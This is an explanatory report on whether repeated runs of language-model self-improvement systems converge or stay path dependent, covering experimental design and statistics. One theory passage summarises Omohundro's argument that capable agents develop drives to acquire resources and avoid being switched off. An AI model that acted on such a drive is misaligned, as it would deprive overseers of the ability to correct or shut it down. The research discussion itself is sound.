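# Convergence and path dependence in self-improvement systems driven by language models

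## How these systems work and what it means for their runs to converge

A self-improvement system driven by a language model is a program that repeatedly asks the model to rewrite some text or code, measures how well each new version works, and builds further versions from those that do well. The text or code may be an instruction to the model, a program that solves a mathematical problem, or the software through which the model acts. Most such systems date from 2023 or later. A run is one complete execution of the system, from the starting text or code to the end of its budget. Because a language model's output is partly random, two runs of the same system rarely propose the same changes in the same order. They may still end with much the same design, or each may keep features that result from chance events in its early steps.

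A language model alone only produces text. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern agent as a foundation model coupled with a scaffold. The foundation model is a large network that its developers trained in advance. The scaffold, which many papers call a "harness", consists of the prompts, memory, tools and control logic that turn the model's output into actions. In a coding agent, the scaffold lets the model open files, run commands and edit software.

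### The loop

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists what such a search over programs needs: a task with an automatic scorer, an archive of stored candidates, at least one model that writes changes, and a procedure that selects which candidates are used in later rounds.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent, the earlier version that the model will change. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) always uses the best agent so far. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) picks parents at random, favouring those with high scores and few working offspring. In the variation step, the model reads the parent's code, often along with logs of its failures, and writes a changed version. The system runs that version on the scoring task and records the result. In the selection step, the system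 either discards any change that doesn't help or, under a looser rule, keeps every version that still works, since a mediocre program may later lead to a good one. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the accept-or-reject step in symbols, where A(t) is the agent at round t and A′ is the proposed replacement. If the system accepts the proposal, A(t+1) = A′; otherwise A(t+1) = A(t). A system that keeps an archive of earlier versions is less constrained, because the next parent need not be the latest version.

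The agent that Robeyns and colleagues built started with a tool that could change a file only by overwriting all of it, even to correct one line. Early in the run, the agent wrote itself editing tools that work on ranges of lines and on diffs (lists of the lines that differ between two versions). The system scored every version of the agent on the same benchmarks. In one of them, the agent has to edit a file to match its state after a real programmer's next change. The starting agent scored 0.82 on this benchmark, and its first two revisions scored 0.87 and 0.92. On fifty problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, the same three agents scored 0.17, 0.14 and 0.17.

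Which of them becomes the next parent depends on a utility that counts more than accuracy:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost / $10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time / 300 s))

A problem earns half the utility if the agent runs out of time. Applying this formula to the published averages, with the four benchmarks weighted equally and no timeout penalty, gives rough utilities of 0.593 for the starting agent, 0.598 for the first revision and 0.560 for the second. The second revision was the best at editing files, but it comes last because it was also the slowest and most expensive. The agent with the highest utility writes the next change, and the first revision leads the starting agent by so little that a second evaluation could easily reverse their order.

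### What the model rewrites, and what stays fixed

The loop stays much the same whatever the model is rewriting. Promptbreeder rewrites a prompt. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve rewrite a task program, such as a procedure for constructing a mathematical object. Zhou and colleagues do not count this alone as self-evolution, because the agent that writes the programs does not change. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites the agent's own scaffold, and STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, rewrites the improvement procedure, which is the program that improves other programs. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two later systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that also make the modification procedure editable.

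The boundary between rewriting a scaffold and rewriting the improvement procedure is blurry. A coding agent that gives itself a better editing tool will use that tool for its next self-modification, so it has also changed its variation step. Its selection rule may stay fixed, though. Zhang and colleagues, for example, did not let the agent modify the archive or how parents were chosen.

In most of these systems, the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, stay frozen. Whatever a run has learned is therefore stored in prompts, code and saved results, which a researcher can read and compare with those from another run. Frozen weights also mean that every version in every run relies on the same underlying model. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes an exception in which the model answers 500 problems, receives a summary of its successes and failures, and writes a program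 that edits its own weights.

### Four levels of convergence

Convergence here means that separate runs end up alike in some way. Runs can be alike in one way and differ in another, so the kind of likeness has to be stated each time.

| Level | Two runs agree when |
|---|---|
| Score | their final programs earn about the same result on the scoring task |
| Behaviour | their final programs do the same things on the same inputs: solve the same problems, call the same tools, give the same outputs |
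| Strategy | their final programs use the same method, described apart from the exact code |
| Code | the text of their final programs matches, line for line or at least in structure |

If two runs each end with an agent that fixes 100 of 200 bugs, the runs have converged in score. If only 60 of those bugs are common to both agents, the runs have not converged in behaviour. Even if both agents fix the same 100 bugs, their strategies may differ. One may make several attempts and pick the best, while the other makes a single attempt and runs the tests after every edit. And even if both make several attempts and pick the best, one agent's program may be three times as long as the other's and share no line with it.

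Agents can also share a strategy but score differently. Zhang and colleagues describe two agents, descended from the same starting program, that both set out to replace whole-file overwriting with finer editing. One kept the old edit command and added options for changing particular lines or tokens. The other replaced the command with one that swaps a passage of text for another, provided the original passage occurs exactly once. They scored 23.3% and 40.5% respectively on SWE-bench. The gap does not cleanly measure the difference between the two designs, because the agents are branches of a single run and the system tests its strongest agents on more problems than its weak ones. Whether the agents share a strategy also depends on how it is described, since both adopted "finer editing" but only one adopted "exact text replacement". No degree of detail is the natural choice for these descriptions,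 which makes strategy the hardest level of convergence to measure fairly.

Scores are the easiest thing to compare across runs, and published repeats often compare nothing else. *Evolve as a Team* (2026) reports three complete repetitions of a process that improves a team of agents, with a mean pass rate of 53.1% and a standard deviation of 1.6 points on one set of coding tasks. This is good evidence that the gain does not depend on one lucky run, but it does not show whether the three teams resemble one another. Pelleriti and colleagues point out that a higher score can come from a new algorithm, from retuned constants, from a recombination of ideas the model already had, or from overfitting to the scorer.

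### Path dependence, noise and slowness

A system is path dependent if chance events early in a run change where it ends, and further search does not remove the difference. Suppose the model, the scoring task and the starting program are fixed, and let h and h′ be two histories that the first few rounds could produce by chance. The system is path dependent if the distribution of endings after h still differs from the distribution after h′ when both searches have had ample time to continue. A gap between two final scores is not enough to show path dependence, because one can arise in at least three other ways.

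One is measurement noise. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports ten evaluations of a single unchanged scaffold on a suite of twenty games, and the suite scores had a standard deviation of 3.99 points. The experimenters chose that scaffold after seeing the main results, and data from one scaffold cannot establish a general threshold. Still, two runs that finish four points apart may have produced equally good agents.

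Runs can also search differently without any lasting effect. *RRSI* (2026) separates this "search uncertainty" from uncertainty in evaluation and measures it by repeating every main run once, changing only the randomness in the model's proposals. The two sets of final scores differed by at most 1.8 points on one benchmark and by 0.6 points or less on the other eight test sets. The paths must have differed in detail, yet they led to nearly the same scores. Two runs per setting is a small sample, and the comparison covers only scores, not the designs the runs produced.

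The remaining possibility is that one run is only slower than the other. Run A might begin by caching files and run B by writing a line-editing tool. If A adds the editing tool twenty rounds later and B adds the cache, the early accident changed only the order of discovery. An experimenter who compared the runs at round ten would mistake this for path dependence. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to let the lagging run continue and see whether the gap closes.

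Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026), in *Fork-and-Flush*, come closer to that test. They ran eight copies of one agent on the same programming-contest problem, with the same model and initial state. The best scores levelled off between 68.3 and 100.0, and the gaps stayed wide after considerably more computation. This looks more like path dependence than slow convergence, although the stalled runs might still have improved with a larger budget.

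An early accident can plausibly have lasting effects because later proposals build on earlier ones. Robeyns and colleagues remark that later feature ideas were often variations on the first ones, and that a poor start, such as a fixation on caching open files, tended to lower the quality of what followed. They call this "path dependency", though they observed it while working with the system and did not measure it by comparing runs. *AgentGA* (2026) gives a similar account of a single agent's working session, in which each turn adds to a record that the agent reads on every later turn. Two sessions with the same starting conditions may diverge because the agent happened to open a different file first.

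Path dependence, like convergence, has to be defined at a particular level, such as the code or the score. Two runs may settle permanently into different code and still reach the same score every time. That sort of path dependence is harmless to someone who only wants a good agent, but it is the main result for someone who wants to know which designs such systems tend towards.

### Seeds, narrowing and stopping

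The word "seed" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a random seed, which is the source of chance that differs between otherwise identical runs. Many papers also use it for the starting program, which is the code or prompt from which a run begins. AgentGA's "agent seed", for example, is a starting condition. The difference matters because a run with a new random seed repeats the experiment only if the starting program stays the same.

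*LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) compares runs that evolved heuristics, rules that guide a planning program's search, from either a "blind" heuristic that offers no guidance or an established one called FF. Final scores ranged from 0.528 to 0.606 for runs that started from the blind heuristic and from 0.543 to 0.586 for those that started from FF. Three of the nine blind runs beat every FF run. The starting program seems to have affected how much the final scores varied as well as how high they were, and an average over both groups would have hidden this.

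Experimenters often cannot fully control the random seed of a commercial model. *Habitats* (2026) fixed the seeds for its own code across three runs but supplied none to the hosted Gemini model that proposes the changes, so complete runs may not be exactly reproducible. Exact reruns are rarely possible in this field, so a repeat is usually a fresh draw from the same distribution.

Convergence can also refer to two things that happen within one run, narrowing and stopping. Narrowing means that a run returns to a small set of forms as it continues. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) found this in *Mutation Without Variation* when they had models change programs repeatedly with no scores to select on. Most changes led back to a structure that had already appeared, with small substitutions inside it. Separate runs can all narrow without agreeing, since each may return to a different set of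 forms. Stopping means that a model declares it needs no further changes. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) uses "converge" in this sense when it reports that some models converge in every run and others hardly ever do. Two runs can both stop early and end with quite different prompts.

### Three reasons for runs to agree

When separate runs do end alike, there are three obvious things that they may have had in common.

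The first source of convergence is the shared model. If the same network generates every proposal, the same ideas will tend to come up whatever the task.

The scoring task can also make runs converge, by rewarding some changes and penalising others regardless of who or what proposes them. Robeyns and colleagues gave their agent five minutes per problem and counted time and cost in its utility. They acknowledge that much of the early improvement came from features that made editing faster and cheaper. A different time limit might have favoured different features.

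The starting code, which includes the instructions that researchers write for the variation step, can also lead runs to converge. If the code lacks an obvious tool, adding it is a natural next step. Instructions can influence runs more directly. The prompt in *Recursive Self-Editing*, for example, suggests editing weights by comparing the network's internal activity on right and wrong answers and removing the direction that separates them. If two runs both used this method, the shared prompt would explain why.

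These causes are hard to separate in practice. Two independently built agents, one from Robeyns and colleagues and one from Zhang and colleagues, both moved from overwriting files to editing parts of them. But both relied mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet for self-modification, worked on problems from SWE-bench Verified, and began with an editing tool that could only replace a whole file. Because all three causes were present, we can't determine from these two systems which one produced the resemblance. To attribute it to one cause, an experimenter has to vary that cause while holding the other two constant.

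### Why the answer matters

Whether runs converge affects how far a single run can be trusted. Zhang and colleagues report that one run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, and the fifteen-iteration run of Robeyns and colleagues cost about $7,000. At those prices, researchers will often publish one long run and describe what it produced. If runs converge in strategy, readers can learn something about the system in general from that description. If they converge only in score, the reported gain may generalise, but the list of discovered features does not. Under strong path dependence, even the gain could vary widely from run to run.

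The question is also relevant to arguments that assume sufficiently advanced reasoners will arrive at the same decision procedures. For example, in a 2017 paper on multiverse-wide cooperation, Caspar Oesterheld argues for cooperating with distant agents whom one can never contact. His argument depends on enough of those agents reasoning about decisions in a similar way. Runs that agree because they all use the same model would be weak evidence for that kind of assumption.

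## Theories that predict convergence or path dependence, and how to test them

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement leads very different machines to the same way of making decisions, an architecture that comes from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. Economists who studied how technologies spread came to expect path dependence instead, because an early accident can determine which of several designs wins. Biologists have had much the same disagreement about evolution, and they have tested it with experiments whose designs can also be used for language-model runs.

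### Omohundro's argument for convergence

The architecture has two parts. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it, and a subjective probability distribution records how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. To judge an action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the results to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

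Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) explains why systems as different as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms and theorem provers should all come to behave as if they maximised expected utility. He relies on a theorem that an agent must behave this way unless it has what he calls vulnerabilities, which use up its resources and give it nothing that it values in return. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to get C, then B, then A again, leaving it with what it started with and $3 less. Inconsistent beliefs can lose an agent money too. An agent that puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain also at 60% will pay 60 cents for each of two bets that return $1, one on rain and one against it. It spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather.

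The theorem alone does not show that any system will reach that endpoint. The argument also requires a system that has goals, chooses its actions to serve them, can inspect and change the machinery that makes its choices, and looks for vulnerabilities in situations that have not yet come up. Removing those vulnerabilities must also be worth the resources it takes, a condition Omohundro (2009) states himself in *AGI-08 Talk*.

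Omohundro argues that a self-improving system would consider every possible circumstance in advance, whereas evolution corrects irrational behaviour only in circumstances that actually occur. His example is a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and flew at it every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this habit if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers.

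Even if all this holds, the systems converge on a decision procedure but can still have different goals. One might seek money and another world peace. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) expects them to share some intermediate aims, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after being switched off. He calls these aims drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless explicitly counteracted.

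In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales rejects the argument even for very capable systems. The mathematics requires an agent's preferences to satisfy four axioms. Arguments exist that violating three of them (completeness, transitivity and independence) exposes the agent to a guaranteed loss, but nobody has produced one for the fourth, continuity. An agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however small, violates continuity without ever facing a certain loss. Bales also points out that a vulnerability does no harm until something exploits it, while removing it takes effort that could go elsewhere. Company boards face strong competition and still decide by majority vote, which can give a board circular preferences even when no member has them.

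Bales's last objection, that any behaviour maximises expected utility under some choice of utilities and probabilities, matters most for comparing runs. If we know only that two agents maximise expected utility, and nothing about their goals, we know nothing about what either will do. Bales thinks a weaker claim may still hold, that pressure to be competent pushes systems towards unexploitable behaviour, particularly in the situations they are most likely to meet.

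### What a frozen model and a benchmark leave out

Several of Omohundro's premises do not hold for most of the systems in the previous section. First, the agent need not have any goal of its own that it would want later versions to keep. The experimenter chooses the scoring task, a fixed program applies the selection rule, and the model writes a change because it is prompted to.

The model also has limited access to itself. It can read and edit its scaffold but not its weights, which have the most influence on how it chooses between options. If the model makes inconsistent choices, a revision can add a consistency check around it but cannot remove the source of the inconsistency.

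The requirement to look ahead also isn't met, at least in the selection step. If an agent has circular preferences among three software libraries, but no problem in the benchmark offers all three, it will earn the same score as a version without this flaw. In this respect the loop is closer to the evolution that shaped Omohundro's bird than to his self-improving machine. Unlike evolution, a language model may notice an untested flaw while it writes a change, but a system that accepts only changes that raise the score will discard the repair.

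The remaining pressure is towards whatever the scorer measures. Robeyns and colleagues included time and money in their agent's utility, so their loop rewarded efficiency, one of Omohundro's drives. If every run became faster under that rule, that would be little evidence about whether capable agents come to share a decision procedure.

### The Gödel machine and its starting point

Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already described a self-improving system that meets much stricter conditions. A Gödel machine begins with a routine for solving problems and a second routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, what is known of the environment, the costs and rewards, the utility function u, and the machine's own starting code. The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites together with proofs about them, and the machine adopts a rewrite only when it has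 proved that

u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the current code)

Keeping the current code includes continuing to search, so a proof of the inequality shows that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls the accepted rewrites globally optimal, with no risk of getting stuck at a local optimum.

This optimality is relative to what each machine starts with, so it does not guarantee that all Gödel machines end up alike. Machines with different utility functions will accept different rewrites. Machines with the same utility function but different axioms may also diverge, because a Gödel machine has to ignore even real improvements if it cannot prove them. Unlimited computing power would not remove this problem, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system of this kind that covers arithmetic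 leaves some truths unprovable.

The proof searcher also affects what the machine finds. In Schmidhuber's version, the searcher tests short programs that write proofs. If the programming language has K instructions, a program of length l receives search time in proportion to K^(−l). With ten instructions, a program of length eight gets a thousandth of the search time of a program of length five. A language that expresses a given proof more briefly will therefore lead the machine to it much sooner. The rewrite it then adopts may replace the searcher itself, which changes what the machine finds afterwards.

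This is dependence on the starting code, and it doesn't require chance events. Two identical Gödel machines running on deterministic hardware with identical inputs would have identical histories. In the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, the model proposes changes partly at random, and a benchmark score replaces the proof. The system can use this score to rank a candidate against programs already tested, but not to show that adopting the candidate is better than searching for longer. Without the proof, the system has no guarantee of avoiding local optima, and different runs may get stuck at different ones.

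### Increasing returns and the Pólya urn

Omohundro's account of efficiency helps show when runs should fail to converge. He argues that a self-improving system will divide its resources so that the last unit spent on each part adds the same utility. Suppose an agent splits a fixed budget between x units for writing solutions and y units for testing them, and its score is f(x) + g(y). At a balanced split, f′(x) = g′(y). If each further unit adds less than the one before, only one split satisfies this condition, and runs that adjust step by step should all reach it. If each further unit adds more than the one before, the balanced split is the worst one available, and a run that starts slightly to either side of it will move further in that direction.

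The economist Brian Arthur analysed this second situation in a 1989 paper on competing technologies. In his model, customers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Suppose a customer's own preference is worth 5 points and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to it. While the two are nearly level, customers choose the one they prefer, so the lead changes at random. Once one technology is 6 adopters ahead, every later customer chooses it, including those who prefer the other. If the two start level, the market takes 36 arrivals on average to reach this point, and either technology is equally likely to win.

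Paul David's 1985 essay on the QWERTY keyboard gave the best-known example of path dependence. Typists learned QWERTY because offices used it, and offices bought it because typists knew it and retraining was expensive. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later argued that there was only weak evidence that a better layout had lost out. Their objection challenges the claim that QWERTY's adoption did harm more than the claim that it was an accident. A scaffold could become locked in similarly. If an agent has written its prompts, error messages and other tools around one editing command, switching to a better command may lower the score until the agent rewrites everything else to match.

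The Pólya urn, a simple random process, shows how lasting such effects can be. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, returns it, and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball drawn is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. If that draw is also red, the probability rises to 3/4.

After n draws, every possible number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. With two draws, the chance of two reds is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chances of two blues and of one of each are also 1/3. In any single history the red share settles, because each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills. Going from 50 reds among 100 balls to 51 among 101 moves the share by about half a percentage point. But across many histories, the values at which the share settles are spread uniformly between 0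 and 1. Someone who watched only one urn might mistake its stable value for a property of the procedure.

The effect of the first draw does not fade as drawing continues. The final share of red averages 2/3 across histories that begin with red and 1/3 across those that begin with blue. An urn whose first draw is red ends up mostly red three times out of four. This meets the definition of path dependence given earlier.

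By contrast, an agent might use one of two editing methods and, in each round, keep its current method with probability 0.9 and switch with probability 0.1. If it starts with method one, the probability that it is using method one after n rounds is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8^n, which is 90% after one round, 55% after ten and 50.6% after twenty. The agent usually keeps its method from one round to the next, but the effect of its starting method fades. Runs that began differently would still look different after three or four rounds and would be statistically indistinguishable soon after, so a short experiment could easily lead researchers to mistake this agent for an urn.

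Real searches will rarely fit either process exactly. In the urn, red and blue are equally good, whereas a scoring task can favour one strategy strongly enough to overcome a bad start. A system that builds on strategies in proportion to how many stored versions already use them behaves much like the urn. Zhang and colleagues instead favour parents with few working offspring, which has the opposite effect. Theory can identify these opposing pressures, but finding out which is stronger in a given system requires repeated runs.

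### Replaying the tape in bacteria

Evolutionary biologists faced the same problem, with only one history of life to study. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life and expected a very different living world to result. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagreed. He accepted that evolution can take many routes but held that it has few destinations, according to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* gives his reason, which was that a finite set of niches poses problems with a finite number of engineering solutions. In this report's terms, Conway Morris attributed most of the similarity between lineages to the scoring task.

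Gould thought the experiment of restarting life impossible. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, review 51 laboratory studies that ran it on a small scale. They also note that Gould described the experiment in two ways. In one version he restarts life from identical conditions, which shows how much outcomes vary through chance alone. In the other he changes something slight at the outset, which shows whether that particular difference in history matters.

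The longest of these studies began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single clone. They have since evolved separately for more than 65,000 generations in identical flasks with limited glucose. Blount and colleagues report that all twelve now grow much faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. Most have reached very similar fitness, though small differences persist. Beneficial mutations have accumulated in many of the same genes, but the exact DNA changes are rarely the same. The populations' fitness varied considerably when the researchers grew them on other foods.

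Across the studies in the review, replicates also tended to agree most in fitness and less in the traits and genes behind it. The language-model equivalent would be a set of runs that match in score, overlap in strategy and differ in code. The result on other foods suggests also testing the final agents on a benchmark that was not used to select them, which takes little extra work. Agents that score equally on the original benchmark may differ on the new one.

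The flasks also contain citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After more than 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it, but the other eleven have not. The cause might have been a single, extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations might have made the ability easier to evolve. Lenski's group had frozen samples every 500 generations, so Blount and others could revive clones from 16 points in the population's past and rerun its evolution, thousands of times in all. Citrate use evolved again only from clones that dated from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier change had made it more likely by then.

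Later work found that the trait would have been slightly useful to the original ancestor, became harmful once the bacteria had adapted to glucose, and became slightly useful again after further mutations. Similarly, how useful a change is to a self-rewriting agent can depend on the changes it has already made. For example, if an agent's attempts are all alike, adding a step that picks the best one won't help until another change makes the attempts vary.

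In another replay from the same experiment, Woods and colleagues repeated a contest between two lineages from one population. The eventual winner had started with lower fitness, but they found that it was more likely to produce large beneficial mutations. A self-improvement system that always builds on its current best agent would have discarded that lineage.

### Separating adaptation, chance and history

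In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues published a way to separate the effects of adaptation, chance and history on an outcome. They took one clone from each of Lenski's twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose and founded three new populations from each. These 36 populations then evolved for 1,000 generations on maltose instead. Adaptation is the change in the average over all populations, chance is the variation among populations that share an ancestor, and history is the variation between groups with different ancestors beyond what chance would produce.

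The clones differed greatly in fitness when first grown on maltose, but adaptation quickly made their descendants similar, largely erasing the effects of history. History and chance had more lasting effects on cell size, which is less closely tied to fitness. If the same holds for language-model agents, features that barely affect the score are the most likely to preserve the effects of early accidents.

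The calculation works equally well for agents. Suppose three starting programs score 20, 30 and 40, and an experimenter runs the same system three times from each. The final scores are 48, 50 and 52 from the weakest program, 50, 52 and 54 from the middle one, and 52, 54 and 56 from the strongest.

- **Adaptation:** the overall average rises from 30 to 52, a gain of 22 points.
- **Chance:** the variance within each group is 4.
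- **History:** the group averages are 50, 52 and 54, which also have a variance of 4. Chance alone would give averages of three runs a variance of 4/3, so about 2.7 is left for history. Among the starting programs the variance was 100.

Most of the initial difference has gone, and the rest may be due to chance. By a standard analysis of variance, group differences at least this large would occur about one time in eight even if the starting program had no lasting effect. The chance component also includes noise in the scoring. If repeated evaluation of one unchanged agent gave a variance of 3, only 1 of the component's 4 points would reflect differences between the agents themselves.

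Blount and colleagues conclude that adaptation is less able to make populations converge when they have been diverging for longer or in more distinct environments. So an experiment that starts from two lightly edited copies of one scaffold may find convergence that would not occur between scaffolds from unrelated research groups.

### From flasks to language-model runs

The review groups laboratory studies into three designs, and each has a counterpart for language models.

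| Design | With bacteria | With a self-improvement system | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel replay | Found several populations from one clone | Repeat the run with the same model, scoring task and starting program | How much runs differ through chance alone |
| Analytic replay | Restart from samples frozen at different times | Restart from archives saved at different rounds | When an outcome became likely |
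| Historical difference | Move populations with different pasts into one new environment | Give agents from different runs the same new scoring task | Whether differences from the past last |

Mutations in bacteria arise without regard to whether they will help, so when separate populations change the same genes, selection is a strong candidate for the cause. This inference is weaker for language models because their proposals are far from random. Ten runs may all add a line-editing tool because the scorer rewards it, or because the model proposes one whenever it is given a file-editing program. A parallel replay can't separate these explanations because it keeps both the scorer and the model fixed, but it does show how much variation to expect from chance alone.

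To find the cause of a similarity, the experimenter changes one shared factor and leaves the others alone:

- **To test the model's role,** use a different model with the same scoring task, starting program and instructions. If the line-editing tool disappears, the original model was at least partly responsible. If it remains, the result is harder to read, because models trained on much the same public code may share the habit.
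- **To test the scoring task's role,** keep the model and code but reward something else, for example by removing the penalty for slow answers. Choosing parents at random, without regard to score, is a more drastic version of this test.
- **To test the starting program's role,** give one group of runs a scaffold that already has a good editing tool and another group a scaffold that lacks one. The instructions for the variation step need a separate comparison, since they can suggest a strategy outright.

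Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, a strong model might find the same tool from any starting program, while a weak model might find it only if the starting code contains a hint. Detecting this requires testing every combination. Two models, two tasks and two starting programs give eight combinations, so five runs of each makes 40 runs. These would cost $280,000 at the $7,000 that Robeyns and colleagues spent on one run, or $880,000 at the $22,000 reported by Zhang and colleagues. Smaller models and shorter runs would cost less, but the runs still need to be long enough for slower ones to catch up.

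### How much a few runs can show

Because runs are expensive, many conclusions rest on only about three of them. Suppose none of three runs develops a certain strategy. If the strategy occurs in a fraction p of all runs, the chance that all three lack it is (1 − p)³. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or about 0.63. A strategy absent from three runs could therefore occur in up to about 63% of all runs, at the usual 95% confidence level.

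The same formula gives the number of runs needed to find a rare strategy. If a strategy occurs in 3% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.97^n, which reaches 95% at n = 99.

| Independent runs | Highest plausible frequency of a strategy never seen (95% bound) | Chance of seeing a 3% strategy at least once |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 63% | 9% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 26% |
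| 30 | 10% | 60% |
| 99 | 3% | 95% |

These figures apply to separate runs. A thousand agents in one archive share a starting program and often many ancestors, so they do not count as a thousand independent observations. Lenski's experiment is long, but it also has few separate populations. Citrate use evolved in one of the twelve, so the underlying frequency could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%.

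Agreement in a few runs is weak evidence too. A strategy that appears in all three runs of an experiment may occur in as few as 37% of runs overall, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. The problem gets worse when researchers look for shared features after the runs. Suppose there are twenty possible strategies and each turns up independently in 40% of runs. Any particular one has a 6.4% chance of appearing in all three runs, but the chance that at least one of the twenty does so is about 73%. Researchers can avoid this problem by listing the strategies of interest before the runs begin.

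### Comparing sets of strategies

Runs usually share some strategies and differ in others, so an experiment needs a measure of partial agreement. The Jaccard overlap divides the number of strategies that two runs share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose run A ends with line editing, several attempts per problem, automatic tests and a file cache, while run B ends with line editing, several attempts per problem and summaries of error logs. They share two of the five strategies, so the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4. But if we count both automatic tests and summaries of error logs as "uses feedback from running the code", the runs share three of four strategies and the overlap rises to 0.75, although neither program has changed.

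An overlap of 0.4 or 0.75 therefore means little alone. A researcher can interpret it by comparing runs that share a possible cause with runs that don't, using the same categories throughout. For example, three runs with model M and three with model N, all with the same scoring task and starting program, form six pairs within a model and nine between models. If the average overlap is 0.60 within models and 0.35 between them, the difference is 0.25.

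A permutation test checks whether such a gap could easily arise by chance. If the model made no difference, the labels M and N would be arbitrary, and any other division of the six runs into two groups of three would be equally valid. The researcher calculates the gap for every possible division, and the p-value is the fraction of these gaps that are at least 0.25. The researcher has to reassign labels to whole runs, not pairs, because each run belongs to five pairs and one unusual run affects all five.

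With three runs per model, there are only ten distinct ways to divide the six runs into two equal groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/10. Even a perfect separation between the models would miss the conventional threshold of 0.05. Four runs per model allow 35 divisions and a minimum p-value of about 0.03, and five allow 126 divisions and a minimum of about 0.008.

The averages matter as well as the gap between them. If average overlap is 0.8 both within and between models, the runs agree regardless of which model wrote the changes, and the scoring task or the starting program is the more likely cause. If both averages are 0.1, the gap is also zero, but the runs have hardly converged in strategy. Whoever labels the strategies should not know which model produced each run. Otherwise, a researcher who expects runs of the same model to agree may give their strategies similar labels,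 which would raise the measured overlap.

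## Published runs of self-taught optimizers and prompt evolution

Comparing strategies across runs requires a list of strategies from each run, which few published experiments include. The researchers who built the earliest systems described what a search found in much more detail than how often it found it. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used, so the scores from 2023 and 2024 are mainly useful for comparing conditions within one experiment.

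### STOP, an improver applied to itself

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, works on programs called improvers. An improver I takes a utility function u that scores solutions, a current solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution, s′ = I(u, s, L), which should score higher than s. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) start from a simple improver I₀ that they wrote by hand. I₀ gives the model the solution and a description of the utility function, prompts it for several better versions, scores them and returns the best.

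An improver is itself a program, so an improver can also work on improvers, provided something scores them. STOP uses a meta-utility, which is the average score an improver achieves on a set D of n practice tasks:

û(I) = (1/n) × Σ u(I(u, s, L)), summed over the tasks (u, s) in D

Each round gives the current improver its own source code as the solution and the meta-utility as the score:

I(t) = I(t−1) applied to (û, I(t−1), L)

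In the first round, I₀ prompts the model for rewrites of I₀, tests each one by having it improve a task program, and returns the best improver as I₁. I₁ then rewrites its own code in the same way. The code that the model rewrites includes the rule for choosing among candidates, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its selection rule fixed.

STOP keeps only one improver at a time, so a run cannot return to an earlier version after a bad round. A run can also get stuck permanently, which is a simple form of path dependence. With weaker models, the proposed rewrites sometimes did so much damage that the system selected an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged. If an improver always does this, I(t+1) = I(t) in every later round, and more budget will not help.

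### How the runs of STOP varied

The main task was learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits, with a label for whether a hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. A few labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. The model did not see this task while rewriting the improver, because the prompt had placeholders in its place, so the task could influence the improver's design only through the scores.

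Zelikman and colleagues ran STOP five times with GPT-4. Average performance on new instances started at about 61% and rose over the first three rounds. They report the mean and its standard error but don't compare the designs of the five final improvers.

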